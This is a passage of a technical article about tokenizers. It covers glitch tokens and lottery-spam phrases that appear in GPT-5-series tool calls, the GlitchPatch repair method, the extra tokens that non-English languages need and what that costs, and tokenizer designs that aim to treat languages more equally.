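Finke tested whether the same was true of GPT-5, whose tables are private, by using Chinese tokens with the highest norms in gpt-oss. He asked GPT-5 and four other OpenAI models to translate each token and name its language, four times per token. Of the 49 tokens in his results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, was always right. Since a token's number doesn't encode its characters, a correct translation is good evidence that GPT-5 had seen that token in training.

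A wrong answer is weaker evidence that a phrase was absent from the training data. The name of one lottery service has a norm of 207.7 in gpt-oss, so the token must have occurred in that model's training data, but all five models failed on it every time. If a phrase appears many times in blocks of spam, a model can learn only that it belongs with other spam. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that the phrases occurred in the first and largest stage of training but not in later stages, which would explain why models given one spam phrase tend to reply with others.

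The phrases that the models recognised also tended to have more search hits on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). GitHub hosts both spam projects that contain the phrases and lists of banned phrases for content moderation. Some of what GPT-5 learned about Chinese pornography sites may come from those lists.

Some of the troublesome entries come from software rather than from foreign or obscene text. Finke found that GPT-4o spelled "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY" in software licences, as "Chanceability". GPT-4o mini could not spell "CHKERRQ", a name from C programs.

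### Lottery phrases in the tool calls of 2026

In early 2026, spam phrases began to appear in model output, mostly in tool calls, even though the users had never typed them. Models operate other software through tool calls, which are just text, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explained in July 2026. The model writes a function's name and arguments in a format it has learned, and the surrounding software runs the function.

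In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 (2026) reported such phrases in messages and code from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Another user in the thread posted a log from 20 February in which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a lottery phrase into the middle of a command meant to look up the date. A third user's GPT-5.2-Chat produced a string of gambling phrases and then repeated a function's name until the user restarted the server. Two of the strings in that output, 东臣 and 平台总代理, are among the tokens Finke tested.

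Later reports involve newer models. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, a company using GPT-5.4 says the model mixed lottery advertising into a call to update a customer's insurance record, so the software never ran the call. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes scheduled tasks that finish normally but end with stray lottery words.

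The model can produce each of these phrases in one step because each is a single token in the vocabulary, but this doesn't explain why the model picks them. One user in *GPT-5.2 occasionally fails to produce valid tool call* tried four models from the GPT-5 series with identical settings, and only GPT-5.2 failed. The whole series uses o200k, according to the documentation of *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, a token-counting library. Something in the later training of particular models, or in the software that runs them, must therefore contribute.

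A user in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* could no longer reproduce the spam after removing two settings, one of which limited tool calls to zero. That setting may have blocked the tokens the model was about to write and left it to choose among entries it would normally never pick, but this is a guess. OpenAI's support account asked for examples and didn't give a cause.

The spam also supports the conclusion from the embedding norms. If OpenAI had removed these phrases entirely from the training text, they should be among GPT-5.2's least likely outputs.

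OpenAI has probably kept the vocabulary since then. Willison (2026) describes a test by William Liu, who sent 31 sample texts to seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 and found that each text had the same token count in every model. Different vocabularies would be unlikely to produce matching counts for all 31 texts, though OpenAI has not confirmed that the models share one. The counts also don't show how well GPT-6 handles the spam entries, since OpenAI could have trained the model on them.

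Reports of glitch tokens in other companies' models need more care. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post about Anthropic's Claude, describes a short phrase of ordinary English that makes the model write what looks like another user's prompt. A paper on glitch tokens cites the post as an example, but no strange vocabulary entry is involved.

### How many entries count as glitches

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports many more glitch tokens than earlier work. The team had a model repeat each entry in its vocabulary, spell it character by character, and count its characters. An entry counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests. Land and Bartolo had typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary as glitch tokens with their repetition test.

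| Model | Entries | Fail repetition | Fail repetition or spelling | Fail any test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 9.15% | 12.93% | 17.17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 7.84% | 10.52% | 12.38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.80% | 9.55% | 11.86% |

Some of the gap arises because models often make spelling and counting errors even with common tokens. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures reflect problems with particular tokens, not just a general weakness at counting. But the larger of the two Llama models fails on 6,148 fewer entries than the smaller one, even though they have the same vocabulary, so the tests partly measure the model's skill. The tests also had Qwen answer without reasoning first, which makes spelling harder.

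Even repetition alone gives a failure rate of about 7% to 9%. The pass mark makes a bigger difference than Land and Bartolo's shortlist. They usually tested only the most suspicious 2% of a vocabulary, but when they tested OLMo's whole usable vocabulary, only 0.4% of the tokens failed. They failed a token only if its probability stayed below 1% in three prompts that made copying easy. Tang and colleagues gave one plain instruction and required the model's answer to match byte for byte. A token that the model copies correctly two times in five would easily pass Land and Bartolo's test but probably fail Tang and colleagues' test.

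They also included entries that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo excluded. The low figure is the better estimate of how many entries are barely trained. The repetition column is more relevant to someone who needs a string copied exactly on the first attempt.

### Replacing the token without deleting the merge

Tang and colleagues tried to repair faulty tokens by deleting the merges that create them, so that the tokenizer leaves the text in smaller pieces, but this made matters worse. In Qwen3.8-27B, the fragment "rastructure" is a glitch token, but BPE also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which works normally. Without that merge, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the tests on it.

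Deleting the last merge of every glitch token in Qwen's vocabulary repaired about 12,000 of the 29,451 glitch tokens but broke about 14,200 normal ones. The share of faulty entries rose from 11.86% to 12.74% in Qwen and from 17.17% to 18.91% in Llama 3.1 8B. Also deleting earlier merges broke even more tokens.

GlitchPatch leaves the merges unchanged. The tokenizer runs as usual, so "Infrastructure" still becomes one token. The program then searches the finished sequence for token IDs on its list of glitch tokens and replaces each with several normal tokens that decode to the same bytes, as it does when "rastructure" appears by itself.

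No fixed rule for choosing the split works well. Replacing each token with the two pieces that BPE merged to make it repaired only 38% to 44% of cases in three models. GlitchPatch therefore searches for a good split of each token in advance. It ranks the possible splits by how reliable their pieces are, takes up to eight, and discards any that fail a basic test of repetition, spelling or counting. It scores the rest on twelve further questions:

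U = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 · Δ / 8

Here m₊ is the number of questions the model answered correctly with the original token, N_fix is the number of wrong answers the split corrects, N_reg is the number of right answers it makes wrong, and Δ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model originally got 4 of the 12 right, and a split with two extra tokens corrects 7 of the other 8. If the original four stay right, U is 7/12 − 0.005, or about 0.58. If one of them becomes wrong, U drops by 0.5 to about 0.08. The program requires U to be above 0.05, and the winning split must then pass four new questions.

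Across ten models from six tokenizer families, this repaired an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens and cut the average failure rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. Three earlier methods that change a model's weights or internal computations repaired between 25% and 71%. No normal token got worse, but the design guarantees this, because a model tested on a normal token receives exactly the same input as before. In a more informative test, the team asked about normal words next to a replaced token, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

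About 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens have no alternative split, because they are single bytes or other short units. The list also works for only one version of one model, and building a new one took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors. For users with lottery phrases in their tool calls, the bigger limitation is that GlitchPatch changes what a model reads but cannot stop it from writing a spam token on its own.

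### Agents that pass exact strings

A person who asks a chatbot about a word it misreads will usually notice that the answer makes no sense, but an agent may pass the wrong string on to another program. In one example, Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fortawesome", a name that occurs in the software packages of a popular icon library, and it described a game about building forts. When they put a space between "fort" and "awesome", it described the icon library.

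To measure such errors, the researchers sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them in three tasks closer to real use. The models answered 43.7% of questions about a named thing correctly, copied 39.5% of strings exactly and completed 52.6% of code identifiers. The GlitchPatch repair raised these figures to 69.3%, 65.7% and 68.3%. The tokens that the broad definition picks out therefore cause errors outside the test that flagged them.

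It is less clear how often an agent encounters such a token. A tokenizer seldom produces fragments like "rastructure" from normal text, and few businesses handle the names of Chinese lottery sites. Identifiers, product names and database fields are more likely sources, because people create them by running words together.

The damage also depends on what the agent does next. A misspelled function name usually causes an error message, so the agent can try again, but a misspelled customer name can enter a database without one. The spam in tool calls is easier to notice but can be frequent. One user in *GPT-5.2 occasionally fails to produce valid tool call* counted failures in 6% of all messages, including malformed calls with no spam in them. That is one company's count on one model, but a booking or payment system could not run with that failure rate.

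Developers can avoid many copying errors by not having the model retype strings. An agent can move a file or database value with a command that refers to it by position, and ordinary code can check that any name the model writes exists before using it.

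## How many more tokens other languages need than English

In o200k, a Hindi translation takes about one and a half times as many tokens as the English original, down from about five times in GPT-4's vocabulary. Text in Amharic, which tens of millions of people in Ethiopia speak, still takes almost seven times as many tokens as English in o200k, so an Amharic speaker pays almost seven times as much to send the same text.

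### Measuring with parallel texts

This ratio is the token premium. For a language L and a set of n sentences that exist in both languages,

P(L) = [T(x₁) + … + T(xₙ)] / [T(e₁) + … + T(eₙ)]

where eᵢ is an English sentence, xᵢ is its counterpart in L, and T counts the tokens that a given tokenizer produces. If the English sentences come to 1,000 tokens and the Hindi ones to 1,530, P is 1.53.

The texts have to be parallel, meaning that they express the same content sentence by sentence. Otherwise the ratio would also depend on how much content each text contains. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, can be measured without parallel texts, but the amount of meaning in a word varies between languages. Suppose a tokenizer splits *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* into four tokens and "sewage treatment plant" into three. The fertility is 4 in German and 1 in English, but the German takes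 only a third more tokens.

Even with parallel texts, the result depends on the translator. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, ran two independent Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the same tokenizer and got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15. Differences of a few hundredths between audits therefore mean little.

The premium also depends on the averaging method. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) computes a ratio for each item and then averages the ratios, which gives short items more weight than the formula above does. If one item takes 3 tokens in English and 9 in another language, and a second takes 97 and 141, the totals give a premium of 1.5, but the two ratios average 2.23.

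The premium also can't show which model is cheaper, because each tokenizer is compared with its own English token count. Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, has a premium of 1.07 for Marathi. But *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that Sarvam-1 needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does. Measured against GPT-4o's English count, Sarvam-1's Marathi figure is 1.25.

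*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens for about 2,000 sentences of translated news. The current tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude needed about 84,000 tokens for the English version, while six other companies' tokenizers needed 52,000 to 54,000. Claude needed 1.45 times as many tokens for French as for English, a premium in the middle of the range, but its French count was about 70% higher than Mistral's. Buyers should therefore compare providers by the price of a whole document, not the price per token.

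### Which premiums have fallen

Serval credits Petrov and colleagues with introducing the term in 2023, when they found premiums of up to 15. With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used at the time, a text took about 1.6 times as many tokens in Italian as in English, 2.6 times as many in Bulgarian and 3 times as many in Arabic. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) connected token counts to commercial prices and found that speakers of many supported languages were paying more for worse results and often lived where the services were already less affordable.

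Câmara's audit shows what has changed since then. It compared 31 languages on seven tokenizers, using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which exists in hundreds of languages. The table gives some of the token premiums he found for OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 vocabularies and the Chinese company DeepSeek's vocabulary.

| Language | OpenAI 2023 | OpenAI 2024 (o200k) | DeepSeek-V3 |
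| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.70 | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| Korean | 2.43 | 1.36 | 1.55 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 2.97 |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 1.69 | 2.09 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.18 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 | 3.63 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 4.49 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 7.69 |

OpenAI's vocabulary doubled from about 100,000 entries to 200,000 between 2023 and 2024. The change helped the large languages of Asia most and made little difference for Nigerian Pidgin, even though most of Pidgin's words come from English. These figures still matter for OpenAI's newer models, since Liu's matching token counts suggest that the company kept the larger vocabulary, o200k, through GPT-6.

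Chinese is the only language in the table that can need fewer tokens than English. It needs 0.84 times as many with DeepSeek's tokenizer and 0.90 times as many with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 tokenizer. On Serval's news texts, the ratio is 0.95 for DeepSeek and 1.03 for the newer Qwen3, so only DeepSeek's tokenizer uses fewer tokens for Chinese than for English on both kinds of text. A different choice of merges could remove any advantage English has.

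The Indian audit by Arimbur and colleagues used different texts, 2,009 sentences from the FLORES-200 translation collection, and found a similar fall for Hindi, from 4.78 to 1.57. It covers 25 combinations of language and script, including smaller languages. On o200k, the median premium is 1.82, but the premium is 5.01 for Odia, a language of eastern India, and 13.72 for Santali in its own Ol Chiki script, up from 12.76 on the 2023 vocabulary.

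The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) has looked at 200 languages. It aims to connect technology developers with communities whose languages AI systems represent poorly, according to LILT's *Introducing CLEAR* (2026). By the coalition's count, text that takes 13 tokens in English takes 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. Those are premiums of 2 and 6, close to the o200k figures in the other audits. In one model, the language with the highest count needed 17 times as many tokens as the one with the lowest, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Rest of World. Even among the 20 languages most used online, the highest count was between 1.5 and 5 times the lowest. These ratios are premiums over English only where English has the lowest count.

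Well-resourced European languages also need more tokens than English. Serval found that French needs 31% to 58% more on seven current tokenizers, and that Chinese needs fewer tokens than French on six of them. In *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) sent 3,000 sentences through twelve of the newest models and recorded how many tokens each one billed. Swedish took 32% to 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish took up to twice as many as English. In GPT-6.1's vocabulary, "meeting" is one token, but the Swedish *mötet* is two, "mö" and "tet".

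### Why some languages need more tokens

Without any merges, a three-byte Amharic letter would take three tokens and an English letter one. But merges also affect the token count. Chinese characters take three bytes too, but with DeepSeek's merges, Chinese needs fewer tokens than English. Odia and Bengali letters take three bytes each, but the premium on o200k is 5.01 for Odia and 1.72 for Bengali.

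The rest depends on whether a language's byte pairs are frequent enough in the tokenizer's sample to be merged. Almost none of Santali's are. GPT-4o's tokenizer averages 26.09 tokens for an English FLORES sentence, so the Santali version averages about 358. Each letter in Santali's Ol Chiki script takes three bytes, so 358 is roughly the number of bytes in a sentence of 120 letters. The tokenizer apparently produces close to one token per byte. Santali's premium doesn't have to be this high, since it is only 1.81 with the tokenizer of Sarvam's newer models.

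Hindi had a milder version of the same problem in 2023. Arimbur and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokenizer averaged about one character per token in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Its merges had mostly combined bytes into single letters, without going on to combine letters into longer tokens.

To test the effect of the sample's language mix, Serval built tokenizers of 50,000 entries from 48 megabytes of French and English parliamentary text, varying only the share of French. The French premium was about 1.82 with no French in the sample and fell to 1.17 with 25% French. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. A small share of French provides most of the benefit because the most useful merges are also the most frequent ones. The result doesn't carry over directly to commercial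 tokenizers, which have to divide their entries among many languages and programming code.

A language with little text of its own can still benefit from merges learned from a related language's text. Awadhi, Magahi and Bhojpuri are spoken in northern India and share Devanagari and many words with Hindi. Their premiums on o200k are between 1.71 and 1.77, not far above Hindi's 1.57. IT之家 gives Asturian as a European example from the CLEAR study. Asturian is missing from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but it uses Latin letters and resembles better-represented languages such as Italian.

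People write Kashmiri in two scripts, so it shows the effect of script separately from that of language. On Sarvam-1, the premium is 1.74 in Devanagari and 7.25 in Arabic script. On o200k the premiums are much closer, at 2.20 and 2.58, presumably because OpenAI's sample contained plenty of Arabic and Urdu.

Switching to Latin letters used to reduce token counts for the same reason. Many Indians already type Hindi this way, often mixed with English. Arimbur and colleagues compared text in 12 South Asian languages with versions that native speakers had rewritten in Latin letters. On GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin versions needed only 25% to 53% as many tokens as the originals. On o200k they needed about the same number for most languages, and on the newer Sarvam tokenizer they usually needed more. Mizo, a language of north-eastern India, is written in the Latin alphabet but still needs about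 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English on every tokenizer in the audit.

#### Accents and the odd figure for Vietnamese

Yoruba, a West African language, also uses Latin letters, but it marks tones with accents and some vowels with a dot below. Its letter ẹ́ has no single code point, so it is usually stored as ẹ (three bytes) followed by a separate accent (two bytes). Swahili has no such marks, and its o200k premium is 1.42, compared with 3.14 for Yoruba.

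Roy and colleagues also found a high premium for Yoruba. They translated 120 items of beginners' Python help, from error messages to short explanations, into five languages. On o200k, Yoruba's premium averaged 2.37, higher than Tamil's (2.09), Hindi's (1.72) or Bengali's (1.56). The Yoruba figure is less reliable than the Bengali and Hindi ones, because the researchers checked the Yoruba machine translation only for obvious mistakes, while speakers reviewed the other two. But Câmara's figure for Yoruba, which comes from an established translation, is also high.

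The English in the tutoring items may explain part of the difference between the two Yoruba figures. Roy and colleagues left names such as "TypeError" untranslated, as programmers do, and this lowers the premium. In Bengali, the longer items have an average premium of 1.50, but those written almost entirely in Bengali script average 1.79. A premium measured on technical text can therefore understate the premium for ordinary prose.

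Câmara's figure for Vietnamese looks too high. He reports a premium of 3.56 on o200k, more than twice Hindi's, although Vietnamese uses Latin letters and is widely used online. On Qwen 2.5 he reports 1.47 for Vietnamese.

The likely reason is how his copy of the text stores accents. Unicode allows the Vietnamese letter ế to be spelled either as one code point, 7871, which takes three bytes, or as a plain "e" followed by two accent marks, which takes five bytes in total. The two spellings look identical on screen, but BPE works on their bytes, which differ. If the tokenizer's sample mostly used the first spelling, few of the merges for Vietnamese words will apply to the second. Qwen's tokenizer converts text to the first spelling before it applies any merges, and OpenAI's does not.

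That would explain why Qwen does so much better than o200k on Vietnamese, even though o200k has the lower premium on most other languages. Câmara does not report which form his text uses, so this is unconfirmed. If it is right, the figure of 3.56 reflects how this file was encoded more than it reflects Vietnamese in general, and a developer could avoid most of the extra tokens by converting text to the single-code-point form before sending it.

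#### What would remain with equal data

Some of the gap comes from the languages themselves. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each built from text in a single language. The premiums varied widely even when the amount of text, its content and the vocabulary size were held equal. Giving every language the same share of the sample would therefore not equalize their token counts.

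Serval's French texts take 1.36 times as many o200k tokens as the English originals. He splits this ratio into two factors, with the French texts having 1.18 times as many characters and o200k producing 1.15 times as many tokens per character. He warns that the split is only arithmetic, because a tokenizer can give a long French phrase a single token, so extra characters need not mean extra tokens.

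### A premium of 6.8 in money, memory and time

Arimbur and colleagues imagine a customer-support service that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. At GPT-4o's list prices in November 2026, a million tokens cost $2.50 to send and $10 to receive. One English chat therefore costs

800 × $0.0000025 + 400 × $0.00001 = $0.006

Câmara's rounded premium for Amharic is 6.8, so the 800 tokens become 5,440 and the 400 become 2,720. The table also assumes that the model writes 100 tokens a second and has a context window of 128,000 tokens (the limit on how much text it can process at once).

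| | English | Premium of 6.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per chat | 1,200 | 8,160 |
| Cost of 100,000 chats | $600 | $4,080 |
| Room in the window, in English-equivalent tokens | 128,000 | 18,824 |
| Time to write one answer | 4 seconds | 27 seconds |

The context window figure is 128,000 divided by 6.8. The model can still take in 128,000 tokens, but they hold less than a sixth of the content that the same number of tokens holds in English.

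The gap may be smaller in real services, since some of their text stays in English. Suppose the company adds 2,000 tokens of English instructions to every chat. The English chat then costs 1.1 cents and the Amharic one about 4.6 cents, which is 4.2 times as much. Any reasoning that the model writes in English before it answers also narrows the gap.

The choice of model can affect cost more than the premium does. In the same scenario, Arimbur and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o costs about 56,600 rupees a month in English and 283,600 in Odia, while Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model costs about 3,600 in English and 5,100 in Odia. An Odia business using Sarvam's model could therefore pay far less than an English-speaking customer of GPT-4o, though the audit did not test whether the cheaper model's answers are good enough.

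For short questions, the extra cost is tiny. Roy and colleagues estimate that a thousand of their tutoring prompts cost an extra 7 cents in Bengali and 18 cents in Yoruba, counting only the input to GPT-4o.

Long conversations are a different matter, because many programs send the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds a tokens in English, then after n turns the program has sent

P · a · n(n + 1) / 2

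tokens in total. The ratio to English stays at P, but the absolute gap grows with the square of n. Serval simulated this with 5,000 English tokens per turn and a French premium of 1.41. After 10 turns, the French user has sent about 113,000 more tokens than the English user, and after 20 turns about 430,000 more. Providers often charge less for text that they have recently processed, which would shrink the gap.

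A per-token price that rises with input length can push the cost ratio above P. Google charges twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the input exceeds 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, the French conversation passes that threshold on turn 29 and the English one on turn 41. From turn 29 through turn 40, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one, though it has only 1.41 times as many tokens.

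The context window also fills sooner. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the English conversation runs out of room on turn 26 and the French one on turn 19. With a premium of 6.8, a conversation would run out of room on turn 4. Pratyush Choudhury, an investor in Indian AI companies quoted by IT之家, gives the example of a tutor, who has to remember a student's mistakes and the explanations the student has already heard. If that history no longer fits, the teaching gets worse, even if the student can afford the tokens.

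More tokens also mean more computation, and so more electricity. *AI Is More Expensive And Uses More Energy For Languages Besides English* (Madgula, 2026) links the extra energy use to scripts such as Bengali and Devanagari, in which characters combine and change form. A more likely reason is that these scripts have separate vowel signs that take three bytes each. The changes of shape can't be the direct cause, because fonts produce them on screen and the tokenizer receives only the underlying code points.

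Energy use doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the token count. In attention, the step where a model relates each token to the others, the number of operations can grow with the square of the text's length. Serval calculates that a premium of 1.58 means 2.5 times as many of these operations, and by the same rule a premium of 6.8 would mean 46 times as many. But attention is only part of a model's computation, and newer designs limit how many tokens it compares. Serval therefore does not infer energy use or waiting time from token counts, and the figure of 27 seconds in the table assumes a constant writing speed.

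### Token counts and wrong answers

Speakers of languages that need more tokens may also get worse answers. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions translated into African languages. Across 16 languages, the models tended to be less accurate in those with higher fertility (more tokens per word).

The correlation between high fertility and worse answers would appear even if splitting words into small pieces did no harm, because a language with little text online is likely to be rare in both the tokenizer's sample and the model's training text. Rarity in the sample raises fertility, while rarity in the training text leaves the model with less knowledge of the language, even if the tokenizer is perfect.

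An earlier version of the study, *The Token Tax* (2025), reports that models trained to reason before answering scored 8 to 12 points higher on the African languages than models without this training. On the hardest subject, questions about global facts, the gap between English and the African languages shrank from about 25 points to between 12 and 14. Reasoning doesn't change how the tokenizer splits a question, so the token count alone can't determine the size of the gap. The token count could still contribute to it, since reasoning also helps models compensate when tokens hide a word's spelling.

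Zhang and colleagues came closer to an experiment when they converted Qwen3.8-27B to single bytes, which made sequences about four times longer with little loss of accuracy. A model can therefore handle very high fertility in languages that are common in its training data. The result is weaker evidence for Yoruba or Amharic, because the model has seen fewer examples of how tokens combine in those languages.

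A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, with vocabularies that differ only in how finely they split one language. If the model with the finer split were less accurate in that language, the tokenizer would be the cause. Without such a test, high fertility is a useful warning that a model may be weak in a language, but it can't show how much a better vocabulary would help.

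## Attempts to build a vocabulary that treats languages more equally

Ordinary BPE always merges the most frequent pair, so most of the vocabulary goes to the languages that dominate the tokenizer's training data. Developers can change this merge rule, change the pieces that merging starts from, or build a model with no vocabulary beyond single bytes. Several research groups have made token counts much more equal across languages by changing the rule or the starting pieces. The effect on model accuracy is smaller and less certain, and the languages with the least text may not benefit at all.

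### Merging for the worst-off language

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes only how BPE chooses its next merge. Before each merge, the algorithm encodes a set of parallel sentences with the merges it has so far and finds the language that needs the most tokens. It then merges the most frequent pair in that language's part of the training text. The new merge applies to text in every language, so a related language can also benefit.

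Suppose the training text contains the English words "we" 90 times, "go" 80 times and "up" 70 times, and the words "ka", "mi" and "ru" from a smaller language 9, 8 and 7 times. The parallel sentences "we go up" and "ka mi ru" each start as six single-letter tokens, ignoring spaces. The vocabulary has room for four merges, and English goes first when the two languages are tied. The table shows how many tokens each sentence is split into after each merge.

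| Merge | Ordinary BPE | English | Smaller language | Parity-aware BPE | English | Smaller language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | | 6 | 6 | | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | we | 5 | 6 | we | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | go | 4 | 6 | ka | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | up | 3 | 6 | go | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | ka | 3 | 5 | mi | 4 | 4 |

Both methods encode the two sentences in a total of eight tokens, but the parity-aware method uses four for each. It compresses the training text, which is mostly English, less than ordinary BPE does, to 341 tokens instead of 279. This is because the parity-aware method merged "mi", which occurs 8 times, instead of "up", which occurs 70 times.

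Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2n²c̄)

Here cᵢ is the number of tokens that language i needs for the parallel text, n is the number of languages and c̄ is the average of the cᵢ. G is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. In the example, G is 4/32 = 0.125 for ordinary BPE and 0 for the parity-aware method.

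With 30 real languages and 128,000 entries, the new rule cut the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007. The average, which counts every language equally, stayed at about 36 tokens per sentence. Since the average barely changed while the differences between languages shrank, the languages that used to need the fewest tokens must now need more. A company whose customers mostly write in those languages would therefore process more tokens in total, as happened with the training text in the example.

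The rule can also get stuck on one language, because BPE cannot merge across the chunks that pre-tokenization creates, and a language may stay in last place however many merges it receives. One variant therefore limits each of the 30 languages to about 7 of the last 100 merges. Another makes the first half of the merges in the ordinary way and the second half by the new rule, which gives a coefficient of 0.015. A third needs no parallel sentences because the developer sets a target for each language, but it only reached 0.040.

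### What the other languages give up

In a vocabulary of fixed size, each entry added for one language leaves one fewer for the others, unless they share the string. In *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, Kim and Jung (2026) measured this effect by building 32,000-entry tokenizers from text in 101 languages, first in its original proportions and then with at most 50 megabytes per language. The cap reduced the English share of the sample from 29.2% to 1.0%, and the combined share of Chinese, Japanese and Korean from 26.5% to 3.0%.

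Across 204 test languages, the average token count fell by 5% to 7%. But English needed 19% to 20% more tokens, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean needed 35% to 40% more. The count for seven languages in rare scripts such as Tibetan and Ol Chiki changed by less than 4%. The sample contained no text in most of those scripts, so rebalancing it could not produce merges for them.

A larger vocabulary avoids some of this competition but needs more parameters for embeddings. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives the example of Gemma-2-2B, which uses 22.6% of its parameters to embed 256,000 entries. The share is negligible only in very large models, so the trade-off is hardest for small ones, including those meant to run on phones.

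#### One vocabulary from many tokenizers

*MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) builds a separate tokenizer for each of 21 languages, with 8,000 entries apiece, so that languages don't compete for merges. It then combines the lists and gives each distinct string one number. The lists total 168,000 entries, but the combined vocabulary has only 119,716 because many strings appear in more than one list. A program identifies the language of a text and sends it to the matching tokenizer, and the model receives only the shared numbers.

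Each language can also have its own pre-tokenization rules. GPT-4's rules include English contractions such as "'d", so they cut the Turkish *Türkiye'de* ("in Turkey") into "Türkiye", "'d" and "e", splitting the ending *'de*. The French rules in MoTo keep *l'école* ("the school") in one chunk, so BPE can turn it into a single token.

The system depends on identifying the language correctly. Altıntaş and Raffel trained small models to add numbers spelled out in words, and when they sent texts to tokenizers at random, the resulting model did no better than one that read bytes. They also assign one tokenizer to each text, which is a poor fit for text that mixes languages.

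#### Adding entries to a finished model

Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, tried to add vocabulary entries to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, without any training. They created a new token for each character that the model's tokenizer could only represent as several tokens. In the version that worked best on average, the new token's embedding was the mean of the embeddings of the tokens it replaced.

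To test whether the change affected how the model represents text, the researchers compared its final internal state for each sentence before and after the change. The similarity between the two states, where 1 means they point in the same direction, was 0.98 for traditional Chinese, 0.87 for Hindi, 0.73 for Tamil and 0.62 for Amharic. Averaging loses the order of the pieces, which may matter more in some scripts than in others.

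These scores are weak evidence because Churchill and Skiena did not check whether the model still answered questions correctly. They also point out that even a score of 0.999 would mean nothing if the model gave every sentence a similar state. They expect problems when the model generates text, because it would split its probability between the new token and the old pieces. One remedy they suggest is to use the new tokens only for input.

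Adding single characters to a vocabulary can increase the number of tokens in a text. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training of LLMs for Low-resource Languages* (2024), the word उद्घाटनीयम went from 6 tokens to 9 because the new entries displaced multi-character pieces that the original tokenizer already had. Performance improved for all the Indian languages in that study with further training, even when the vocabulary stayed the same.

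### Changing what the merges start from

A letter that takes three bytes needs two merges to become a single token, while an English letter needs none. In *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, Land and Arnett (2025) removed this difference by replacing bytes with two codes per character. The first code gives the character's script and type, such as a Cyrillic letter or an Arabic numeral, and the second gives its position within that group. The scheme splits very large groups, such as Chinese characters, into several smaller ones. It has 468 group codes and 1,448 position codes.

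Every character now starts as two pieces. That is fewer than the average of 2.51 bytes per character for Hindi in Land and Arnett's sample, but nearly twice as many as before for English. After 256,000 merges with the same pre-tokenization rules, both encodings needed about 0.325 tokens per character in Hindi and 0.215 in English, so the starting point made little difference.

The pre-tokenization rules made a much bigger difference. GPT-4's rules split Hindi words at their vowel signs, and no merge can cross those splits. When Land and Arnett switched from those rules to GPT-4o's, a Hindi text needed 36% fewer tokens and a Thai text 26% fewer. The fall in Hindi's premium between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 vocabularies was therefore probably due in part to a better splitting rule, and not only to more Hindi text or more entries.

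Land and Arnett also stopped BPE from joining a whole character to a fragment of the next one. In a Thai tokenizer with 64,000 entries, ordinary merging had produced 42,831 tokens of this kind. The restriction removed nearly all of them and usually made the encoded text slightly shorter. Land and Arnett did not train a language model, so the effect of their encoding on accuracy is unknown.

#### Two encodings in one tokenizer

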